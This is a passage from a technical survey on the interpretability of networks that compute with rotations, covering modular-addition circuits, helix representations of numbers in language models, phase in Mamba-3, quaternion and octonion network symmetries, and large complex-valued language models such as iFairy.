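For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer is 2. The frequency with k = 1 gives the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbours, 1 and 3, a score of 0.62 each. Adding k = 2 and k = 3 brings the correct answer's total to 3 and every other total to −0.5, because all three cosines equal 1 only at the correct answer.

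The second step is difficult for a real network because it multiplies two activations, while a linear layer only multiplies activations by fixed weights. An ordinary complex layer has the same limitation. Nanda and colleagues locate this step in the attention and MLP layers (an MLP is the block of ordinary neurons that follows attention). However, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they didn't explain how the MLP's ReLU neurons produce the required cosines. Later work found that some similar networks use an algorithm called "Pizza" rather than the original "Clock". In these networks, the MLP starts from cosines of half the required angle and doubles the angle by a form of numerical integration.

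Recurrent networks also learn to add using a few frequencies. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) intervened on the weights and found that these frequencies are causally related to high accuracy.

A rotation circuit can be hard to recognize in the wrong coordinates. Modular multiplication, for example, becomes addition of angles when each number is written as a power of a fixed base and its angle is proportional to the exponent. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 × 4 is 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶ = 1. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that in these coordinates, networks that learn modular multiplication use only a few frequencies, as networks that learn modular addition do. The multiplication networks had seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm, because they were analyzed with the Fourier transform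 suited to addition.

### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock algorithm in three language models trained on general text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models added whole numbers from 0 to 99 with 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% accuracy, respectively.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" fitted each number's activation with a "helix" made of a straight line and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In 27 + 38, for example, the circle with period 10 represents 27 by an angle of 252° and 38 by 288°. These add up to 540°, which is the same angle as 180° and stands for a final digit of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2° and 136.8°, and their sum, 234°, stands for 65.

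To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers ran a prompt with the wrong first number and patched in the activation for the right one. In GPT-J, patching the whole activation raised the correct answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) by 8.34 at the best layer. Patching only the nine-parameter helix fit raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions of greatest variance and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the fit's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

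They then traced the computation through GPT-J:

- A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
- MLPs 14–18 build the helix for a + b.
- MLPs 19–27 and a few late heads turn it into the answer.

Patching 20 of the 448 heads produced 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the prompts when the others were fixed at their averages.

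This is good evidence for what the components represent and where the sum appears. There is still no direct evidence of the multiplication, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the MLPs combine the two helices. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities for cos(a + b) and sin(a + b). The helix for a + b also had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues argued earlier that language models do arithmetic with many neuron-level heuristics rather than one algorithm, though both accounts could be partly right.

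### Mamba-3's rotating state

Mamba-3 builds this multiplication into its architecture. It is a state space model, a sequence model that carries a hidden state forward by a linear update at each token. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, made the state complex and let each token determine how far to rotate it. Leaving out a term for the previous token's input, one coordinate of the state follows

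h_t = ρ_t e^{iθ_t} h_{t−1} + b_t u_t, with output y_t = Re(c_t h_t).

The decay ρ_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state remains, and the angle θ_t sets how far that state rotates. The token's value u_t enters the state through the write coefficient b_t, and c_t is the read coefficient. The model computes all of these from its input. Its predecessor, Mamba-2, has the decay but no rotation.

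Lahoti and colleagues prove that this update is equivalent to a rotary embedding whose angles depend on the input. Let Θ_t = θ₁ + … + θ_t be the total turn so far, and define g_t = e^{−iΘ_t} h_t. Substituting this into the update gives

g_t = ρ_t g_{t−1} + (e^{−iΘ_t} b_t)u_t, with y_t = Re((c_t e^{iΘ_t})g_t).

The rotation has moved from the state update to the write and read coefficients, which play the roles of key and query. In Mamba-3, the angle between two tokens depends on both their distance and which tokens lie between them, whereas in a standard rotary embedding it depends only on distance.

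### Parity by hand

Parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, shows what the input-dependent angle adds. Start with a state of 1, turn it by 180° for each 1, and leave it alone for each 0. For the string 1011:

| Bit read | Turn | State | Ones so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | 1 | even |
| 1 | 180° | −1 | odd |
| 0 | 0° | −1 | odd |
| 1 | 180° | 1 | even |
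| 1 | 180° | −1 | odd |

Mamba-2 can't do this because it multiplies the state by a positive number, which never changes the sign. A fixed rotation doesn't work either, because it turns the state by the same angle for 0 and 1.

Parity needs only a multiplier of −1, which is a real number. In the tests by Lahoti and colleagues, a version of the real-valued model Gated DeltaNet that allows negative multipliers also scored 100%. If the state is a single number, counting ones modulo 3 does need a complex multiplier, such as a rotation by 120°, because the multiplier's cube must be 1 and the only real number whose cube is 1 is 1 itself.

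Liang and Song tested small Mamba-3 models on both tasks, training on strings of up to 160 bits and testing on strings of 224. Random guessing would score about 0 on their scale:

| State update | Parity | Ones modulo 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation set by the input | 100% | 95.26% |
| Fixed rotation | 4.05% | 0.85% |
| No rotation | 3.03% | 0.78% |
| Coupled pairs without oscillation | 3.27% | 0.58% |

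In the last version, the two coordinates of a pair still influence each other, but they decay without rotating. It fails, which shows that pairing coordinates isn't enough.

The learned angles are close to the ideal ones. In the parity model, one selected pair turned by 179.51° on a 1 and 0.50° on a 0. In the modulo-3 model, the turns were 119.78° and 0.21°. Liang and Song note that other pairs may behave differently.

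These numbers lead to a testable prediction, assuming that the selected parity pair carries the whole answer, the model reads only its sign, and both turns go in the same direction. Each 1 would then fall short by 0.49° and each 0 would overshoot by 0.50°. On random strings the errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of under 10° after 224 bits. But after 224 ones, the error would reach about 110° and the model would answer incorrectly. If it still answered correctly, the pair couldn't be the whole circuit.

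### Removing and reversing phase in a larger model

Liang and Song also altered the phases in pretrained Mamba-3 models with 1.5 billion parameters. They first set the rotations to zero in groups of neighbouring layers. Accuracy on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, fell substantially for many of these groups. Accuracy on factual relations, such as a country's capital, changed little and sometimes improved.

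They conclude that phase is especially important for using context. This is plausible, but factual prompts are usually much shorter than LAMBADA passages, so less rotation builds up between writing a piece of information and reading it. Padding the factual prompts with unrelated text would help separate the effect of length from that of the task.

They then altered all layers at once and measured perplexity on books. Mamba-3 has a single-input version (SISO) and a multi-input version (MIMO), and the table gives the factor by which perplexity rose in each:

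| Change | SISO, 2K tokens | SISO, 64K tokens | MIMO, 2K tokens | MIMO, 64K tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove rotation | 3.2 | 41.3 | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| Reverse rotation | 7.2 | 74.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Shuffle angles between pairs | 2.4 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Permute decay between heads | 5.4 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If a write and a later read are separated by a total turn of Δ, their contribution is proportional to Re(c·b·e^{iΔ}). Reversing the rotation replaces Δ with −Δ, which changes nothing when the product c·b is real. The damage from reversal therefore shows that many of these products are not real, so the direction of rotation matters. Reversal did the most damage in the SISO version and removal did the most in the MIMO version, so the two seem to use phase differently.

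These factors also don't measure how much a language model needs rotation. Liang and Song trained models with 444 million parameters from scratch, and perplexity on held-out text similar to the training data was 12.60 with rotation and 12.68 without it. The model without rotation stayed stable on long texts but scored lower on long-document tasks (10.61 versus 13.22). At 187 million parameters, the model without rotation did slightly better on those tasks (9.76 versus 9.53). A model trained with rotation comes to depend on it, but training without rotation evidently produces another method, and Liang and Song leave open what that method is.

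One thing rotation may do is limit how much the state grows. If every token writes the same value u, with constant decay ρ and angle θ, the state approaches a magnitude of

|u| / |1 − ρe^{iθ}|.

For ρ = 0.99, this is 100|u| without rotation and 5.8|u| with a turn of 10° per token, because rotation makes successive writes point in different directions. In the pretrained SISO model at 64K tokens, removing rotation raised the cosine similarity between the old state and the new write from 0.294 to 0.474, but the typical size of the state rose only 24%, from 7.6 to 9.4. That increase seems too small to explain a 41-fold rise in perplexity, so much of the damage probably comes from reading the state incorrectly.

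Another experiment supports this. Liang and Song removed the rotation from writing, reading or both during only the last 100 tokens of a 64K-token text:

| Rotation removed from | SISO | MIMO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Reading | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| Both | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Removing both does less damage than removing either one, which is good evidence that writing and reading need compatible phase coordinates. With only writing changed, the model still reads the first 63,900 tokens correctly but misreads the most recent ones. With both changed, it misreads the older tokens, but recent writes and reads match again. Changing both is much less harmful, so most of the mismatch damage seems to come from the last hundred tokens.

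### Comparing contributions in one frame

A circuit analysis of Mamba-3 has to determine how much each earlier token contributes to an output. Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, gives the general formula. In the notation above, token s contributes

(ρ_{s+1} ⋯ ρ_t) · Re(c_t · e^{i(Θ_t − Θ_s)} · b_s u_s)

to the output at token t. Before comparing two writes, one has to rotate each of them by the turns that came after it.

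Take the string 1011 again, but start from an empty state, with no decay, and let every token write the value 1 after its turn:

| Token | Value written | Turn since then | Contribution to the final state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 360° | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 360° | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 180° | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0° | 1 |

The state is 2 because the third token's write cancels one of the others, and deleting that write would raise the total to 3. Comparing the writes directly would miss the cancellation, because all four look like equal contributions that add up to 4.

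Paths can partially cancel, like the inputs to a complex layer, so a description of a circuit has to include each path's signed contribution as well as the total. If the read coefficient is 1, a write of magnitude 1 contributes 0.5 after a 60° rotation and nothing after a 90° rotation.

The example also shows that turning by 180° is only part of a parity circuit. When every token writes to the state, the state is no longer 1 for even and −1 for odd. The trained model must either write selectively or correct for the extra writes when it reads, and the learned angles don't show which it does.

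A token can also affect the output without changing what it writes. Flipping the third bit from 1 to 0 leaves all four writes the same, but it reverses the contributions of the first two tokens and changes the total from 2 to −2. Patching that token in the ordinary way would mix the effect of its own write with its effect on earlier tokens' contributions, so researchers should patch a token's write and its angle separately.

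Mamba-3 has one advantage for this kind of analysis, because its rotating pairs of state coordinates are natural units for a circuit account, unlike single coordinates of Mamba-2's state. Mamba-2 multiplies the whole state of a head by one real number, so any invertible mixing of the state's coordinates gives the same update if the reads undo it. In Mamba-3, the pairs can turn by different angles, so mixing them would generally change the form of the update. The only remaining freedom is to rotate or rescale each pair separately.

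Evidence about either model should hold under these changes of coordinates. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) applies this principle to a real-valued, linear version of Mamba trained to recall values paired with keys. Many different weights implement the same recall circuit, so the paper compares products of weight matrices that stay the same under orthogonal changes of the state's coordinates. It also projects the compressed state back onto the vocabulary and finds that the state approximately preserves the information in the context. The same approach should work for Mamba-3, using each token's contribution to the output, which Rochau proves is the same in every fixed set of coordinates.

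### Which models share one complex basis

Mamba-3's common frame is simple because each pair needs only a running total of angles. Rochau's criterion determines which other state space models can be separated into independent coordinates in this way. One fixed complex basis works for every input exactly when all the possible state-update matrices commute and each is diagonalizable. A matrix is diagonalizable if, in some basis, it multiplies each coordinate by a single number.

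| Shared basis | Models |
| --- | --- |
| Real | Mamba-1, Mamba-2, GLA, mLSTM, RG-LRU, HGRN2 |
| Complex | Mamba-3, S4D, S5, LRU, RetNet, AUSSM |
| None, for typical weights | DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, DeltaProduct, RWKV-7 |

For the models in the middle row, an analyst can find the basis once and then follow each complex coordinate through the sequence. S4, an older model, also belongs in that row if its learned matrix is diagonalizable. Every Mamba-3 update scales the state and rotates the same pairs of coordinates, so the updates commute. If an extension of Mamba-3 had non-commuting updates, no single basis would work for the whole sequence.

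A moving frame can exist even without a shared basis. Rochau proves that if every update is invertible, some frame that depends on all the previous tokens removes the updates from the recurrence. Without a shared basis, however, that frame is an ordered product of matrices, and a running total of angles cannot replace it. How simple a common frame is to compute is therefore more informative than whether one exists.

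### How close these studies come to circuits

Kantamneni and Tegmark give the more complete account of a language model's behaviour and identify specific heads, MLPs and neurons, but their account lacks the multiplication step. In Mamba-3 the multiplication is explicit, but Liang and Song changed phases across whole layers or the whole model, so their language experiments don't show which heads or pairs carry a given piece of information. Their parity model comes closest to a full circuit because it has a single layer and a pair with nearly ideal angles.

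More specific causal tests exist for real-valued Mamba models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) finds circuits with sparse autoencoders and other methods, then copies, amplifies or ablates their activations. Those found with sparse autoencoders had the strongest causal influence but were less consistent on code. A comparable experiment for Mamba-3 would rank the contributions of individual tokens, heads and pairs to a LAMBADA answer, keep the largest, and test whether the model still gives that answer when the rest are ablated.

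A smaller experiment could complete the parity circuit by setting the selected pair's turns to exactly 180° and 0°, ablating the other pairs, and tracing how the model writes to and reads from the remaining pair. If the account above is right, accuracy should persist after the ablation and extend to long strings of ones.

Another possible subject is the model in *Mahalanobis-Based Multi-Head Attention for Complex State Propagation* (2026), which also updates a complex hidden state with input-dependent rotations. It reached perfect accuracy on parity and on matching parentheses. Matching parentheses would be more informative to study, because it requires tracking a depth that can keep growing, while a phase returns to its starting point after a full turn. A circuit analysis could show whether the model distinguishes depths using very small turns, the magnitude of its state, or something else.

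## Non-commutative multiplication and the tracing of paths

In Mamba-3, an analyst can add up the rotations between two tokens in any order, because complex multiplication commutes. Quaternion multiplication is not commutative, but this is mostly not an obstacle to tracing paths through a quaternion network, because circuit analysis already multiplies real weight matrices in the order the network applies them.

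### Products along a path

Suppose one layer multiplies x by the quaternion w₁ and the next multiplies the result by w₂, both from the left. The path contributes w₂w₁x, so the single quaternion w₂w₁ describes it. *Neural Networks at a Fraction with Pruned Quaternions* (2023) notes that the 4 × 4 real matrices for quaternions multiply consistently with the Hamilton product, so the same calculation works in real form. On a given input, an activation function like modReLU multiplies each unit by a real number. Real numbers commute with quaternions, so a single quaternion, w₂w₁ scaled by that number, still describes the path.

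Individual weights in a quaternion network do not commute, which creates a new problem for tracing paths. Two paths that apply the weights i and j to an input x in opposite orders contribute kx and −kx, which have the same magnitude but cancel when added. In a complex network, reversing the order of the weights would not change a path's contribution.

It is also harder to say what one layer adds to a path. In a complex network, turning a hidden unit by 30° turns its contribution to the output by 30°, whatever the later weights are. In a quaternion network, multiplying the unit by a unit quaternion u changes the path to

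w₂uw₁ = (w₂uw₂⁻¹)w₂w₁.

The contribution turns by the same angle, but about an axis that w₂ has rotated. If w₂ = (1 + k)/√2, a turn about i in the hidden layer becomes a turn about j at the output. A researcher who rotates a hidden unit to test its role therefore has to calculate how the later weights rotate the axis before comparing effects.

### Left and right symmetries

In a complex modReLU network, the phase symmetry of a hidden unit and the rotation of the whole input are both multiplications by a unit complex number. In a quaternion network, one of these operations multiplies on the left and the other on the right.

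If a quaternion network applies its weights on the left and its activation function only rescales each quaternion according to its length, then multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias on the left by a unit quaternion u changes its output from h to uh. Replacing each outgoing weight v with vu⁻¹ restores the next layer's input, because vu⁻¹uh = vh. Each hidden unit can have its own u, which has three degrees of freedom, compared with one in a complex network.

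No such correction exists when a unit's output h is multiplied by u on the right. The next layer then receives vhu, and in general no fixed weight can undo the change for every h. But multiplying the whole input by u on the right multiplies every layer's output by u on the right, since W(xu) = (Wx)u. *Quaternion Self-Attention with Shared Scores* (2026) applies weights from the right, so left and right swap in that case.

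The activation function and bias determine which values of u work:

| Activation function | Left, one hidden unit | Right, whole input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescales by length, no bias | any u | any u |
| Rescales by length, added bias | any u | only 1 |
| tanh on each component, no bias | ±1, ±i, ±j, ±k | ±1, ±i, ±j, ±k |
| tanh on each component, added bias | ±1, ±i, ±j, ±k | only 1 |
| ReLU on each component | only 1 | only 1 |

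*On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) explains that componentwise functions usually don't commute with rotations but do commute with permutations, because permutations move values without changing them. Multiplying a quaternion by i permutes its four components and flips two signs. A function like tanh commutes with the sign flips because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), but ReLU does not.

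An added bias breaks the symmetry under right multiplication because it does not rotate with the input. *Complex-Valued GNNs for Distributed Basis-Invariant Control of Planar Systems* (2026) avoids this in a complex network by biasing the magnitude and applying a learned rotation. A quaternion version would have to apply the learned rotation r on the left, because (rq)u = r(qu).

A physical rotation in three dimensions multiplies on both sides, as μxμ⁻¹, so neither symmetry is such a rotation. *3D-Rotation-Equivariant Quaternion Neural Networks* (2019) proves that these rotations commute with an activation function that scales its input by a factor depending only on the input's length, and with a batch normalization that divides by a typical length. They do not commute with ordinary quaternion weights, because Wμ and μW generally differ unless W is real.

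The left symmetry also determines how to compare a unit's values on two inputs, A and B. The product h̄_A h_B stays the same when h becomes uh, because ūu = 1. In the other order, h_B h̄_A becomes u(h_B h̄_A)ū, which has the same angle but a different axis. With h_A = 1, h_B = i and u = (1 + k)/√2, the axis moves from i to j although the network's function has not changed.

### The side on which coefficients act

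A quaternion sparse autoencoder would describe a layer's activations as a sum of directions times quaternion coefficients, and it would need to put the coefficients on one side. *Linear differential systems over the quaternion skew field* (2018) notes that columns of quaternions form a right vector space, in which scalars multiply from the right. This is the correct side when a layer's weights act from the left, because W(dc) = (Wd)c. The layer maps the direction d to Wd and leaves the coefficient c unchanged.

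Suppose a feature has direction d = (1, j), and a unit in the next layer multiplies its inputs from the left by the weights 1 and j. If the feature's coefficient c multiplies d from the right, the unit's response is c + j²c = 0 for every c, so the unit does not respond to the feature. But if the coefficient i multiplies d from the left, the activation is (i, k) and the response is i + jk = 2i. The unit would then seem to respond to the feature for some coefficients and not for others.

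Right-hand coefficients also pass the rotation test, because multiplying each hidden unit by its own u on the left changes d but not c. The choice of side also matters when someone trains an ordinary SAE on the real coordinates and groups its latents afterwards. For unit-length directions, |fᴴg| is 1 whenever g is a right multiple of f by a unit quaternion, but for f = (1, j)/√2 and its left multiple g = i·f, |fᴴg| is 0.

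### Eigenvalues and singular values

Eigenvalues describe how a matrix scales the vectors whose direction it doesn't change. A quaternion matrix has right eigenvalues, which satisfy Mx = xλ, and left eigenvalues, which satisfy Mx = λx. *A New Real Structure-preserving Quaternion QR Algorithm* (2017) notes that the two are generally not strongly related.

*Rayleigh quotient and left eigenvalues of quaternionic matrices* (2020) explains that if λ is a right eigenvalue, so is rλr⁻¹ for every nonzero quaternion r. Right eigenvalues therefore come in classes whose members share a magnitude and an angle but can have any axis. An n × n matrix has n such classes, counting repeats, and the usual convention represents each by a complex number with a nonnegative imaginary part. For the 1 × 1 matrix i, the class includes i, j, k and −i. Right eigenvalues therefore can't distinguish a weight of i from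 a weight of −i, even though these are opposite rotations in a complex network.

The same matrix has only one left eigenvalue, i. Although this seems more informative, left eigenvalues can depend on the basis, according to *Computing Left Eigenvalues of Quaternion Matrices* (2026). In a residual stream whose basis is arbitrary, left eigenvalues fail the rotation test because multiplying the stream by u = (1 + k)/√2 changes the matrix, and therefore its left eigenvalue, from i to uiu⁻¹ = j.

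They can also be misleading for Hermitian matrices, which equal their conjugate transpose and, in the complex case, have only real eigenvalues. *On the Matrix Form of the Quaternion Fourier Transform and Quaternion Convolution* (2023) points out that such matrices may have additional left eigenvalues. For instance, the matrix with rows (0, i) and (−i, 0) has right eigenvalues 1 and −1, but also the left eigenvalue k, with eigenvector (1, j).

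Singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its main directions, cause much less trouble. They are real, and multiplying hidden units by unit quaternions does not change them. The one complication is that each singular value appears four times in the real form of the matrix. Standard software returns four arbitrary vectors for each value, so an analyst should interpret the four-dimensional subspace they span.

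### Two quarter turns in both orders

Order matters most in a recurrent network, which may multiply its state thousands of times. Let the token X stand for a quarter turn about the i axis, with quaternion (1 + i)/√2, and Z for a quarter turn about the k axis, with quaternion (1 + k)/√2. The state starts at 1, and each token multiplies it from the left. The last column follows an arrow that starts out pointing along j:

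| Tokens | State after one token | State after two | Arrow ends at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, Z | (1 + i)/√2 | (1 + i + j + k)/2 | k |
| Z, X | (1 + k)/√2 | (1 + i − j + k)/2 | −i |

The final states differ only in the sign of j, but they represent different orientations. If the state were multiplied by complex numbers instead, both sequences would give the same result. Jia (2026) proves this for any commuting updates, regardless of the state's size, in *Non-Commutative Lie-Algebraic State-Space Models*.

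To find out what one token contributed, an analyst has to multiply all the later updates in order. Because quaternion multiplication is associative, the analyst can compute the product for a stretch of text once and reuse it. Each product is only four numbers.

A probe for orientation must also give the same output for q and −q, because both describe the same rotation. For example, four X tokens return the arrow to its starting point but leave the state at −1. A linear probe therefore fails, as it does on phase differences, and using products of pairs of components again avoids the problem.

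### Reading rotations from the weights

In *Symmetry in Time*, Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026) built HyperSSM, a state space model with quaternion updates. They prove that one quaternion can track the 60 rotations of an icosahedron, but that no number of complex and quaternion channels side by side can track the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Jia proves a related limit, with an example of two sequences of 120 moves that produce different rearrangements. Any layer whose three-dimensional rotations form a finite group ends in the same state after either sequence. HyperSSM gets around the limit by using two layers, with a channel that is always 1 or −1 beneath the quaternion, so its state has five numbers in all.

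The models trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens. On both tasks, HyperSSM's best run in each configuration scored 100% on sequences of up to 1,000. With 32 rearrangements as tokens, the strongest earlier model in the comparison, Gated DeltaProduct, scored 1.23% on sequences of up to 256, where guessing would score 0.83%. The best runs somewhat overstate HyperSSM's typical performance, since its average on that task was 92.3% at the longest lengths and the training procedure restarted runs that were going badly. Shikder and colleagues also chose the number system for each task from its known structure, so the results don't show that training could find the right one.

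The most useful experiment for interpretability simulates a qubit, whose gates are rotations. Shikder and colleagues made each gate rotate 2% too little, about an axis tilted by 2°, and trained one quaternion channel to predict the qubit's final state. The rotation angles of the learned updates matched those of the faulty gates to three decimal places, including 176.400° for a gate that should rotate by 180°. Shikder and colleagues compared only the rotation angles and the angles between axes, because the read-out can compensate for a rotation of the whole coordinate frame.

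This is strong evidence that one can read a quaternion network's computation from its weights, at least when a single channel performs a known kind of task and the training labels are exact. Shikder and colleagues leave open whether one can do the same in large models that mix such channels with attention.

### Mamba-3 with reflections

A September 2026 extension of Mamba-3 makes its updates non-commutative without using quaternions. Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, add a reflection to the state update, which becomes

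h_t = (d_t I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)h_{t−1} + new input.

Here d_t is the decay, k_t is a real unit vector that depends on the token, and β_t lies between 0 and 2. When d_t is near 1 and β_t is near 2, the update reverses the part of the state along k_t and keeps the rest. Two updates commute only if their directions are parallel or perpendicular, or if one of the β values is zero.

They tested the model on rearrangements of five objects, with swaps of neighbouring objects as tokens, and on a shell game. In the shell game, the model sees which of five identical cups hides a ball, watches up to 16 swaps and has to reach for the right cup. The table gives average accuracy over three runs:

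| Model | Rearrangements, 64 swaps | Rearrangements, 128 swaps | Shell game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba-3, one block | 0.78% | 0.91% | 43.33% |
| Mamba-3, four blocks | 52.86% | 2.28% | 74.65% |
| Mamba-3 with reflections | 100% | 99.61% | 100% |
| DeltaProduct, four reflections per token | 100% | 99.87% | 99.99% |

The comparison with one-block Mamba-3 is good evidence that reflections supply what the original lacks. DeltaProduct, an earlier real-valued design, also uses reflections and did about as well on this task. The extension had a clear lead only when the timing of the swaps varied, finding the ball 87.83% of the time after 128 swaps, compared with 21.81% for DeltaProduct.

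Removing Mamba-3's rotations while keeping the reflections helped on long sequences. Without rotations, all five runs scored 100% on 512 swaps, while the average with rotations was 55.31%. Fujii and Yamakita suggest that rotation adds a dependence on phase that this task does not need.

Reflections make the circuit harder to trace than it is in ordinary Mamba-3. No single basis separates the state into independent coordinates, so an analyst has to keep an ordered product of 16 × 16 matrices for each head. If β_t equals d_t, the update also erases one direction completely, and no change of coordinates can restore it.

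Swapping the first two items in a list of five is a reflection, because it reverses the list's component along (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2 and leaves the rest unchanged. If one head of the model without rotations has learned to represent swaps this way, its directions for two swaps that share an item should have a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5, and its directions for swaps of separate pairs should be perpendicular.

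### What the Hamilton product contributes

For ordinary image networks, it is less clear that the multiplication rule matters. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Parcollet and colleagues, in *Quaternion convolutional neural networks for heterogeneous image processing* (2018). They trained a quaternion autoencoder and a real-valued one to reproduce a single greyscale photograph, copying each grey value into all three colour channels. They then gave both networks colour photographs. The quaternion network, with 6,400 parameters, reproduced the colours almost perfectly, while the real-valued network, with 25,000, returned greyscale pictures. They concluded that the Hamilton product lets a network learn the relations between colours.

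The right symmetry suggests a simpler explanation. Both networks used hardtanh, which leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged. If activations stay in that range and biases are negligible, the quaternion network is a linear map M, with

M(Ri + Gj + Bk) = M(R)i + M(G)j + M(B)k,

where R, G and B are the colour channels. The network treats each channel as a separate greyscale image, so learning to reproduce greyscale images is enough to reproduce colour. It doesn't need to know how colours are related, and a real network that applied the same filters to each channel separately would pass the same test. The ordinary real network fails because its three input channels were always equal in training, so the data did not determine which output should follow which input.

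Gaudet and Maida (2020), in *Generalizing Complex/Hyper-complex Convolutions to Vector Map Convolutions*, repeated the experiment without quaternions. Their layer reuses weights by shifting them circularly from one output channel to the next. This layer also reproduced the colours, and they concluded that weight sharing is the only part of the algebra that matters. However, the quaternion network was more accurate on both test photographs, by about 1 to 3 decibels of signal-to-noise ratio.

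The plus and minus signs in their layer may matter too. In the pattern they give for three channels, a weight changes sign when it wraps around. Such a linear layer commutes with a signed shift that takes the grey pixel (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, −1), and repeating the shift gives enough directions to cover every colour. A layer that reproduces grey must therefore reproduce colour, as with quaternions. Without the signs, a shifted grey pixel is still grey and the argument fails. This explanation is tentative because training can change the signs, but it could be tested by keeping all the signs positive.

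On CIFAR-100, the error of Gaudet and Maida's layer was 1.4 to 2.2 points lower than that of quaternion layers at three network sizes. Their CIFAR-10 results are harder to trust because the real and quaternion networks have the same error to two decimal places at every size. In the comparison by Lopez and colleagues, the network with a learned three-part rule also beat the quaternion network on both datasets, though it had more parameters.

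Comminiello and colleagues argue that the algebra gives a network useful assumptions about how channels interact. *Improving Axial-Attention Network Classification via Cross-Channel Weight Sharing* (2021) instead attributes the benefits of quaternion convolution entirely to weight sharing. These experiments don't support so strong a claim, but they give analysts reason not to assume that a quaternion image network computes with rotations.

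### Octonions

Octonions have eight parts, and *Deep Octonion Networks* (2019), which builds networks from them, notes that their product is not even associative. For example, the imaginary units e₁, e₂ and e₄ satisfy (e₁e₂)e₄ = −e₁(e₂e₄). If a path multiplies an input of e₄ by e₂ and then by e₁, replacing the two weights with their product e₁e₂ gives the wrong sign.

The network itself has no ambiguity about how to group the products, because it applies one layer at a time. *Matrix Representations of Octonions and Their Applications* writes multiplication by an octonion as an 8 × 8 real matrix, and matrix products are associative. But the product of the matrices for e₁ and e₂ is not the matrix for e₁e₂. Describing a path through two octonion weights therefore generally takes an 8 × 8 matrix, while a quaternion path takes only four numbers.

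Octonion networks also generally lose the left and right symmetries. If a hidden unit's value h is multiplied by u, changing its outgoing weight from v to vu⁻¹ compensates only when (vu⁻¹)(uh) = vh, which does not hold for octonions in general. The values of an octonion unit are therefore less arbitrary than those of a quaternion unit, even if the activation function depends only on length.

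## What changes if these networks are scaled up

Much interpretability research concerns large language models, few of which use complex numbers. Among those that do, the largest use them mainly to compress weights. The models that preserve phase in every layer have at most 100 million parameters.

### Large models with complex weights

*iFairy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained complex-valued Transformers with 700 million and 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text. Each weight in the main layers is 1, −1, i or −i, times a scaling factor, so it takes two bits. Multiplying by one of these four values requires only sign changes and swaps of the real and imaginary parts. The main competing design, BitNet b1.58, has real-valued weights of −1, 0 and 1, which use three of the four values that two bits can encode.

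At 700 million weights, iFairy's perplexity, averaged over two text collections, was 11.13, compared with 11.51 for a BitNet that Wang and colleagues trained themselves. At 1.3 billion weights the gap was larger, 10.14 to 11.29, but 11.29 is BitNet's published result. BitNet's published result at 700 million was 12.87, much worse than the 11.51 Wang and colleagues got by retraining it, so much of the larger gap may come from differences in training.

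They also trained versions without the two-bit rounding. The smaller one scored 10.08, against 12.33 for a real-valued LLaMA model of nominally equal size, and they conclude that complex architectures have greater representational power. The comparison favors the complex model, because its layer sizes add up to 700 million only if each complex weight counts once. It therefore has about twice as many real numbers as the LLaMA model and does about four times as many multiplications. A LLaMA with 1.3 billion weights scored 11.25, so the complex model still leads at about equal storage. It is unclear how much of that lead is due to complex numbers, because the LLaMA scores also seem to come from the earlier BitNet work.

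With Fairy2i, Wang and colleagues reached 7 billion parameters by reusing a real-valued model, LLaMA-2 7B. They rewrote its layers in the widely linear form Ux + Wx̄, then trained it on another 30 billion tokens while rounding the entries of U and W to the same four values. A second set of rounded weights corrects the error left by the first. At two bits per original weight, the model had a perplexity of 7.85 and an average accuracy of 62.00% on five reasoning tasks, compared with 6.63 and 64.72% for LLaMA-2.

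The evidence that complex numbers help is clearest at one bit per weight, where the complex model had a perplexity of 11.03 and a real-valued model with weights of 1 and −1 and the same training had 11.75. The two-bit result was much better, but this may be due more to its second correction step than to complex numbers, because there was no real-valued model with that step for comparison.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a large quaternion language model. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) is among the closest work. It uses quaternions to compress the keys and values that a language model stores for earlier tokens. One likely reason no large model exists is that text has no obvious need for three-dimensional rotation, which Talebi and Took consider the most useful thing quaternions can model. Another is that quaternion layers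 save memory but do as many multiplications as real layers of the same width, so training takes no less compute.

### Models that preserve phase in every layer

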